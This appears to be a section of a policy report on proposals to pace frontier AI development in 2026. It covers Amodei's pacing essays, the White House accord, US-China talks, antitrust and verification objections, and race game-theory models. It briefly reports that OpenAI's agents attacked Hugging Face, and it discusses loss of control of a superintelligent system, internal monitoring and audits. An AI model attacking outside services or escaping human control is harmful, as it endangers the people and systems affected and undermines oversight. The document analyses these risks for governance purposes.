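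Bova and colleagues note that a firm gives up little by pledging a windfall it considers remote. That argument was easier to make in 2021, before Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares in November 2026, a figure reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) mentions that the company had been boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Shareholders who invested because of that potential may not want the company to pledge a windfall to charity.

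### The pacing proposals

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for it on 12 September, mainly because AI systems were starting to help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His plan has three steps:

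1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones, while keeping advanced chips from China.

The evaluators could help end the race between companies as well as improve safety within each one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are more likely to stop racing when each finds out quickly that the other has stopped. Evaluators at every company could provide that information if their contracts allowed them to share it.

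Musk and Altman welcomed the essay, but neither had endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes four layers of control, including internal monitoring, a team to fix problems and outside audits. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI, and their first deadlines fall after most of the year's releases. The deadline for hiring auditors is in December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)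 reports that the companies agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

### A speed limit for self-improvement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress on 30 November for a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) and pacing in general. Anthropic had already delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks.

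The speed limit is the most concrete part. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on future models, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The table shows how many model generations a developer could complete in a year if it did nothing else during the wait.

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
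|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A waiting period has little effect while development is slow and a large effect if it becomes very fast, so it suits a danger that may never occur. In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff could keep using the previous model to work on the successor. A developer might also avoid the rule by describing ordinary research as safety research.

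On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Each threshold would hold until the evidence was good enough, whereas a waiting period ends on a fixed date unless an agency extends it. But this requires measuring how capable a model is, and current tests often give conflicting results.

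Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he'd support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his disagreement with people who want to stop is mostly about China and verification. If not, it is about whether companies can build powerful AI safely at all.

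### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In late September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. They also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

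Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. However, China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

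A warning channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, and shared testing methods could help both countries find dangerous models, but neither would require anyone to slow down. According to Ya Libnan, there were no new laws and no real enforcement at home eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### Objections to pacing

Rivals who agree to release products more slowly may be breaking laws against cartels. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise companies on this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

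The suspicion is reasonable, because users benefit from differently biased models only while the companies behind them compete, and executives who meet to discuss release dates could also discuss prices. If a law set the pace, each company would be following it rather than an agreement with its rivals, which would avoid much of this difficulty. Companies can also share information about dangerous flaws without agreeing on release dates.

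**Verification.** According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but not the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see a training run can't confirm to a rival that the run has stopped. Checking on other countries is even harder. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* mentions this difficulty in its summary of the plan.

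David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on the fixed costs of audits, which favor the biggest companies. A $2 million audit would cost 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $10 million. Exempting small models would solve that problem, but it would leave unaudited some models that people can download and strip of safeguards.

Karpf thinks the company winning the race shouldn't decide its pace. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the regulator. He complains that Amodei doesn't say how to keep officials honest if they can block a model. This is also a danger of concentrated power, though a regulator that can only stop a system has less power than a project that owns one.

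American companies that slow down could lose ground to China, though by one estimate they would keep much of their lead. They could lose ground to other American companies sooner. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

The 2013 model suggests that an agreement would help even if one team stayed out. In a race between four teams with µ = 1 and no information about capability, three might commit to full precautions. At enmity 0.5, the fourth team then does best by giving up about an eighth of its precautions. It wins 37% of the time instead of 25%, and the risk of disaster is 5%, compared with 50% if all four race.

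At enmity 1, the outsider gives up more than a third of its precautions and wins 61% of the time. The risk falls from 75% to 22%. Each of the three careful teams will probably lose, but its expected payoff is still about twice what it would be without any agreement. A careful team could do even better by leaving while the others stayed, so the agreement would need enforcement.

### The Manhattan Trap

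People who want the United States to hurry often argue that superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would let whoever built it first dominate everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and assume that states understand the stakes and put their own survival first. They conclude that a race would then be self-defeating, for three reasons.

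A state about to lose its security for good might attack its rival's data centres first, even at some risk of nuclear war. Keeping the project secret would be very difficult. China would have less reason to attack if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

People could also lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but argue that it would be worse and more likely if the assumption of dominance holds. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if nobody could control it. It would also probably have to improve extremely quickly to get so far ahead before anyone could catch up, leaving little time to develop new ways to control it.

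Even a system that stays under human control could destroy the American democracy that the race was meant to protect. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, so democracy would depend on their goodwill.

If a race is this dangerous, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with the following payoffs.

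| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back whenever p is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman say verification needn't be perfect.

But the result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is 2 here. If it were 9, a state would need p above one half. If it were 11, racing would always be better, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

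The paper also gives an example in which racing makes sense. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad. It should therefore build, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. That is a far stricter test than one in nine. If war and the loss of democracy raised the total danger of building from 10% to 40%, being 60% sure would be enough. How much trust the two countries need therefore depends on how large these dangers are, which nobody has measured.

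The argument works best against people who expect superintelligence to bring total dominance. It is weaker against people who expect a large but not decisive advantage, because they have good reason to hurry without having to accept that rivals would go to war or that the technology would improve uncontrollably fast. People who expect only modest advantages have less reason to race.

Events since 2024 have also cast doubt on Katzke and Futerman's expectation that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. They thought such a project would need exceptionally large data centres and wouldn't be part of the wider economy. But in 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence were selling their models to millions of customers, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses. This makes it harder to check compliance without exposing secrets, a problem that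 Katzke and Futerman say has defeated many arms treaties.

Leaders must also believe that the danger is real. Trump said in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", and he opposes any global regulation of it, according to VOA. If he expects large gains and little risk, the argument that both sides would be better off holding back won't persuade him.

### What each response needs

The table shows the risk of disaster for the same four teams at enmity 0.5 under each response, assuming it works as intended. Their baseline risk is 50%.

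| Response | What has to be true | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a values-focused project | Every existing team trusts it completely, and it takes the same precautions as the rest | 47% |
| Merging three of the teams | The merged project answers to somebody, and the remaining rival doesn't become more hostile | 0% |
| Pledging half of any windfall, with w = 0.2 | Everybody signs, the winner pays, and the prize is something it can give away | 10% |
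| Agreeing on full precautions, with one team outside | The members can check on one another and don't leave | 5% |

Merging projects, sharing gains or agreeing on a pace could do much more than adding a values-focused project, but the conditions for them are harder to meet. A new project needs money and staff, and can start without its rivals' agreement. By December 2026 there was no sign of a merger of the leading developers or an industry-wide windfall clause. Efforts to agree on a pace had progressed further, with evaluators inside two companies and a channel to Beijing, though no developer was legally required to slow down.

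A values-focused developer might also help bring about an agreement. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. He thinks this works best for a company in the lead, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. OpenAI matched his offer on evaluators. But Anthropic's success is one reason the leading companies are so close together, and why none of them wants to slow down alone.

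Pacing is easier to try out than a merger. Companies can stop using evaluators who prove useless, but a government that had put all advanced AI in one project might never be able to restore the earlier balance of power. Donors can't negotiate treaties, but they could fund research into inspections that show whether a developer has slowed down without revealing how its models work. The companies and the two governments would need such inspections before they could safely rely on one another's promises.
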